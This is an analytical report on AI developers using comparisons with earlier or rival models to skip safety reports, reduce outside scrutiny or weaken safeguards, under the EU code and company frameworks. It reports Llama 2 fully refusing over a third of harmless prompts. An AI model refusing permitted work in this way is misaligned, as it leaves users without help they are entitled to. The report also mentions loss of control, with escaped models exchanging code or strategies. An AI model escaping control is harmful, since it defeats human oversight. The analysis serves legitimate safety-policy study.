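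Meta's comparison of Llama 2 with other models lacked a neutral definition of harm. The raters used Meta's content standards, which Meta acknowledged were probably biased towards Llama 2. ChatGPT could lose points for an answer that OpenAI's policy allowed but Meta's standards did not. Meta also warned that its prompts were limited and that the guidelines and the raters' judgements were subjective. It noticed that another model, Falcon, had few violations partly because its answers were short, which also made them less helpful.

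Röttger and colleagues, who created the XSTest benchmark, later tested Llama 2 on 250 harmless prompts that looked dangerous, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. With Meta's default instructions, the model fully refused more than a third of them. Llama 2 may therefore have achieved its low violation rate partly by refusing too much, though this does not refute Meta's claim about violations.

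### Releases without a safety report of their own

Developers sometimes use a comparison to justify publishing no new safety results. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, and a spokesperson told TechCrunch that the model did not need a separate one because it was not a frontier model. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, later argued that GPT-4.1 offered no new ways of interacting with a model and was no more intelligent than o3, which OpenAI had already tested. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, countered that system cards are AI companies' main way of telling outsiders what safety testing they did.

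Heidecke's argument works best for dangerous capabilities. If GPT-4.1 is less capable than o3 at every step of making a weapon, and o3 is below the risk threshold, GPT-4.1 should be below it too. But a less capable model can still refuse fewer harmful requests. The security company SplxAI ran about 1,000 simulated cases and found that GPT-4.1 strayed from its task and allowed deliberate misuse more often than GPT-4o. In May, OpenAI published a web page of safety results that included GPT-4.1, giving outsiders some of the missing evidence about its behaviour.

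OpenAI made a stronger claim when it released o3-pro in June 2025. It said that o3-pro used the same underlying model as o3, and so referred readers to o3's system card. Because the weights are identical, some tests do not need to be repeated, such as a search for dangerous knowledge that the model can recall without much reasoning. But the products still differ, because o3-pro spends longer on each problem.

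The extra reasoning could make o3-pro safer or more dangerous. Reasoning helped Grok 4.1 Fast resist attacks in Cisco's tests, but more reasoning effort greatly raised Fable 5's score on a hard coding test. Capability results for o3 may therefore understate what o3-pro can do. OpenAI could have checked by using o3-pro's longer reasoning setting to rerun the tests on which o3 came closest to a risk threshold and a sample of harmful requests.

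## When may a developer rely on the comparison, and is that sound?

In June 2025, OpenAI decided for itself that o3-pro was similar enough to o3 that the two could share a system card. A month later, the European Union published a code of practice that sets conditions for such shortcuts and lets a developer do less checking when a new model is no riskier than an earlier one. Some developers' own safety policies go further and let them weaken their safeguards when a competitor has released a comparable model without similar safeguards.

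### What the European code requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that developers can show compliance by following a voluntary code written by independent experts. The code's safety rules, set out in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, require signatories to assess at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

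Appendix 2 reduces some duties for a "similarly safe or safer model". The developer makes the comparison separately for each risk, so a model might qualify for manipulation but not for cyberattacks. It first needs a "safe reference model", which has to meet three conditions:

1. It went on the market before the code's publication on July 10, 2025, or it has been through the code's full risk assessment with an acceptable result, and the AI Office (the EU body that oversees these models) has received the report.
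2. The developer making the comparison has "sufficient visibility" into its design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards.
3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

The date rule lets older models serve as references without an assessment under the code. OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 both came out early enough. Evidence that a model is dangerous can still disqualify it. For instance, R1's poor results under jailbreaks might count against it if its answers were good enough to help an attacker.

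The visibility condition rules out most competitors' models. The code assumes that a developer has enough visibility into its own models, and into any model for which it has all the information needed to do the full assessment itself, including the weights. Developers of closed models don't give competitors their weights. Even when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, each had only interface access. A competitor's closed model might still qualify in rare cases, because the code doesn't say that visibility is insufficient in every other case, and Williams and colleagues consider it unclear whether developers may use competitors as a baseline for safety risks. But the developer would have to justify the choice to the AI Office and allow for everything it couldn't see. In practice, the reference will nearly always be the developer's own model or one with open weights.

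The new model then has to meet three conditions of its own:

1. The developer does not foresee any materially different way in which the new model could lead to the harm.
2. Its scores on relevant, up-to-date, lightweight benchmarks are all lower than or equal to those of the reference model, "within a negligible margin of error". The developer may disregard minor gains in capability that do not materially increase the risk.
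3. No known difference between the models, including in their safeguards, could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and there are no other reasonable grounds to expect one.

The benchmarks evidently measure dangerous capabilities, since a lower score counts as safer. A model that refuses more requests but is better at hacking could therefore fail. If the benchmark were the Firefox test in which Mythos 5.1 beat Mythos 5, the newer model would not qualify on cyberattack risk unless Anthropic could show that the gain was too minor to matter.

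The other two conditions cover changes that benchmarks don't measure. Giving a chat model control of a web browser might create a new way to cause harm. Publishing a model's weights would leave its scores unchanged but let users remove its filters.

Requiring the new model to score no higher on every test would be very strict without some tolerance. If two equally capable models took ten independent tests, the new one would score lower on all ten only about once in 1,000 comparisons. But the code does not specify how large a "negligible" error can be. A developer might call any difference that is not statistically significant negligible, which would make the requirement easier to meet with smaller tests.

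### Safety margins and the six-month rule

The code also requires a "sufficiently wide safety margin" to allow for measurement error and missing information about the reference model. This margin requires the new model to do better than the reference model, whereas the margin in a non-inferiority test lets it do slightly worse.

Suppose both models complete 60 of 200 hazardous tasks. The new model's true success rate could still be about 7.5 percentage points higher than the other model's. To rule out any increase with 95% confidence, the new model would have to complete 45 tasks or fewer. The code does not require this calculation or set a margin, so the developer has to choose one and justify it.

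A model that qualifies is exempt from several duties:

| Duty | What the developer no longer has to do | When the exemption applies |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Have independent outsiders evaluate the model | For each risk on which the model qualifies |
| Monitoring after release | Give outside evaluators free access to the model, its reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards | For each risk on which the model qualifies |
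| Updates to the AI Office | Send a new report every six months for its most capable models | If the model qualifies on every risk the developer has identified |
| Publication | Publish a summary of the model's safety report | If the model qualifies |

If all of a developer's models qualify, it also doesn't have to publish a summary of its overall safety framework.

The developer still has to run its own tests, report serious incidents, and explain to the AI Office how both models meet their conditions. The exemptions don't allow it to weaken its safeguards, and doing so could disqualify the model. But they mostly remove outside scrutiny, so the AI Office may be the only outsider able to check the comparison. This reduced scrutiny seems reasonable for a slightly cheaper version of a well-tested model, but it is riskier when the two models differ in ways that a lightweight benchmark might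 miss.

A reference model can lose its status, for example if someone discovers a serious danger in it. The developer then has six months to find another suitable reference or complete all the work it had skipped. The model that relied on the reference can stay on the market in the meantime, provided its own risks remain acceptable. Six months is a long time in this industry. Anthropic, for example, released Fable 5.1 about three months after Fable 5.

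The code treats theft of model weights differently. A developer does not have to meet the security requirements for a model whose capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model that anyone can download. The baseline can be a competitor's model. The reasoning is fairly strong, because a thief gains little from stealing weights that are worse than free ones. The wording leaves unclear whether the model must be weaker in every dangerous subject, and a model that is worse than Kimi K3 overall could still be better at virology.

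### Clauses that allow weaker safeguards

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which sets out how the company handles severe risks, has had a section on marginal risk since April 2025. If another developer released a highly dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI could "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". It would first have to rigorously confirm that this had happened and conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support the claim that they are more protective. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

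In May 2026, OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it complies with European and Californian law. The sections on risk assessment do not repeat the 2025 clause about competitors. In them, OpenAI says it will not deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels unless it adds enough safeguards. But OpenAI (2026) announced at the same time that the *Preparedness Framework* "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, so the clause apparently still applies.

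Anthropic's clause has changed more. The first version of its policy, in 2023, allowed looser restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" and in consultation with government authorities. The 2024 version broadened the exception. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) promised to keep risks "below acceptable levels". But if a competitor was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent measures, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". It reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. It also promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

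Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. The version cited here (2026) took effect in July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on December 2. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Even if AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, the company may go ahead "based partly on a marginal risk analysis", meaning an argument that its own systems add relatively little to the risks that other AI systems unavoidably pose.

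If Anthropic uses this argument, it has to report how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors, how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company, must both approve the report.

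Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy started with strong future safeguards, which Anthropic could lower if competitors did not match them. The new policy instead starts with weaker commitments, which Anthropic will strengthen if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. The change did not lower the safeguards already in place.

Other companies' clauses are less explicit. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework allows weaker security for a model that is not meaningfully more capable than less secure public models. Meta's 2025 framework classes a model as a "critical" risk only if a catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model". Read literally, this rule would exempt two equally dangerous models from different companies, because a criminal could use either one instead. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applies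 the rule.

### The argument, and how railways differ

The argument for these clauses is that if criminals can already get help from one model, a second model that refuses them only sends them back to the first. Extra safeguards on the second model then prevent little harm, but they take time and money and may block legitimate users.

Comparison with existing systems is also accepted in European transport safety. The GAMAB principle (from the French for "globally at least as good"), often applied to railways, requires that a new system be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art.

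GAMAB, the rail principle, and the competitor clauses compare a new system with different existing ones. Suppose three comparable models comply with 1%, 3% and 20% of dangerous requests. If the first represents the state of the art, GAMAB would hold a new model to about 1%, and the standard would tighten as technology improved. A competitor clause could let the new model's rate rise to nearly 20%. A new railway system also often replaces an old one, so equal safety leaves the total risk about the same, but a new AI model usually adds to the models already in use, so the total risk can rise even if the new model is equally safe.

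### Does matching a competitor add little risk?

Williams and colleagues tested the companies' argument in October 2025. They divide the decision into three judgements: that the other model is dangerous enough, that its safeguards are weaker, and that lowering the company's own safeguards would not meaningfully increase total risk. Each judgement is difficult. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it had not yet determined whether its own model had passed the threshold for stronger safeguards, and it knows far less about competitors' models. A company that overestimates a competitor's capabilities or underestimates the competitor's safeguards is more likely to loosen its own safeguards. If a company had an independent 80% chance of getting each judgement right, it would get all three right only about half the time.

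Even if all the measurements are correct, the argument fails unless attackers know about the more dangerous model and can easily use it. Williams and colleagues question both conditions. A criminal may know only the most famous chatbot, and switching from a hosted product to an open-weight model may take powerful computers and some technical skill.

Suppose, for example, that 100 people want help with an attack. Forty know of an open model and can run it, and it helps half of them. The other 60 use only a popular product, which has safeguards and helps 2% of them. About 21 people get help in total. If the popular product lowers its safeguards to the open model's level, that number rises to 50. If all 100 had been using the open model from the start, the number would have been 50 either way, and the companies' argument would have been right.

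Attackers might also combine two models with different strengths, as in the Fable 5.1 tests where a weaker second model supplied critical steps. Williams and colleagues think a second poorly protected model would probably give attackers some additional help.

For accidents, the argument fails almost completely, because people harmed by bad advice did not seek out the most dangerous model. Suppose a competitor with one million users gives dangerous health advice to one user in 1,000, and a product with 100 million users gives it to one in 10,000. Together they endanger 11,000 people. If the larger product's safeguards fall to the competitor's level, the total rises to 101,000. Loss of control is similar, since each additional unsafe model is another chance for something to go wrong, and several escaped models might exchange code or strategies.

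A company that weakens a safeguard may also face greater legal liability, because it can no longer say the danger was unforeseeable. Williams and colleagues compare this to a worker who develops cancer after working in five asbestos mines, any two of which would have been enough to cause it. Protecting the worker at only one mine would not have prevented the disease, but courts in some jurisdictions would still hold each mine liable.

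### How developers answer

Anthropic mainly replies that pausing could be worse. If a careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on leading models. This argument supports continuing to develop models, but it doesn't by itself show that any particular safeguard is too burdensome to keep. Anthropic wrote in its 2026 policy that the situation had not yet arisen.

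Google DeepMind also argues that some protections do society much less good unless the whole industry adopts them. This is most convincing for securing model weights, and less convincing for filters that stop a popular chatbot from giving dangerous advice, because those filters protect the chatbot's users whatever other companies do.

OpenAI responds to the fear of a race to the bottom by promising to stay more protective than the other developer. If every company kept such a promise, none would become less protective than the first company to weaken its safeguards, but all of them could come close. If attacks succeeded 60% of the time on the least careful company's model, another company could let the rate on its own model rise from 5% to 55% and still keep the promise, though it would also have to show that overall risk had not meaningfully increased.

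Anthropic's 2026 policy also has clauses that can raise its own requirements in response to competitors' safeguards. If Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with highly capable models can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, it will match or exceed their overall protection, and delay its own models until it can. If a single competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard, and Anthropic could also bear the burden of adopting it, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily delay a release. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether these situations apply.

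Williams and Freund at first viewed the rewrite rather negatively but came to see it more positively. A strict promise with an escape clause gave Anthropic an incentive to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it was not, and they think it is better for a company to be honest about which promises it will keep. They also worry that other developers will copy the weaker commitments without the new reports, and that Anthropic still largely judges its own progress. The reports let outsiders see the argument but do not give Anthropic better information about its competitors.

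### How small losses add up

Comparisons with a recent model also allow the gradual drift described earlier. With a margin of 2 percentage points, losses over five releases can add up to 10 points, and with a ratio margin of 1.5, five releases could multiply the violation rate by 7.6.

Drift at the full margin is unlikely if the tests are sound, because a model that is worse by exactly the margin has only a 5% chance of passing. But models with smaller losses pass easily. The table shows what would happen if the first model had a violation rate of 4%, each later release were 1 point worse than the one before, and testers used a 2-point margin and 20,000 independent prompts per model.

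| Release | True violation rate | Chance of passing against the previous model | Chance of passing against the first model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 6% | 99.7% | 5% |
| 3 | 7% | 99.2% | below 0.1% |
| 4 | 8% | 98.4% | below 0.1% |
| 5 | 9% | 97.4% | below 0.1% |

All five releases would pass against their predecessors about 95% of the time, although the last breaks the policy more than twice as often as the first model. Larger tests do not help, because each result is correct as a comparison with the predecessor. A comparison with the first model would probably have stopped the second release.

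Medical statisticians call this problem "biocreep". A slightly worse drug passes a non-inferiority trial, doctors adopt it, and it becomes the comparison for the next drug. If each new drug had to keep only half of its predecessor's benefit, as little as 3% of the original benefit could remain after five generations. Trial designers usually guard against this by comparing each new drug with one whose benefit over a placebo is well established, rather than with the latest drug to pass.

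Comparisons can form a chain, as they have with medical devices. In the United States, a company can bring many kinds of device to market by showing "substantial equivalence" to a device already on sale, often without a new clinical trial. The older device may have reached the market the same way. A later recall of the older device does not automatically reopen the decisions that relied on it. For example, the manufacturer of ProteGen, a surgical sling, recalled it in 1999, but products cleared by comparison with it stayed on sale. The European AI code's six-month rule is stricter in this respect.

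One remedy for drift is a fixed baseline. OpenAI's threshold for help with known biological and chemical weapons compares a model with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of weapon suggests comparing with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Fixed baselines become harder to use as they age, because few testers will remember how novices worked in 2021 and developers retire old models.

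A fixed reference also allows a developer to give up later safety improvements. If the first model's violation rate was 4% and a later model's was 1%, a 2-point margin around the first model would still allow a new model to have a rate of almost 6%. Using the safest release so far as the reference would set the limit at 3%, which is closer to the rail principle.

The other remedy is an absolute ceiling, a level of risk that no model may exceed, however dangerous its competitors are. In the table, a ceiling of 6% would rule out the third release. A ceiling is easier to set for a violation rate than for the chance of a catastrophe, which nobody can measure well.

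The European code allows comparisons but also limits absolute risk. Developers must judge every model's risks acceptable before release, regardless of the reference model. The code also seems to prevent long chains of comparisons, in which each model becomes the reference for the next. A reference model released since July 2025 must have completed the full assessment. A model that relied on the exemptions has skipped parts of that assessment, so on a natural reading it cannot serve as a reference. Anthropic's policy sets no such limit on risk and allows the company to continue when the absolute risk across the industry is high, provided it acknowledges the risk and explains why it is going ahead.
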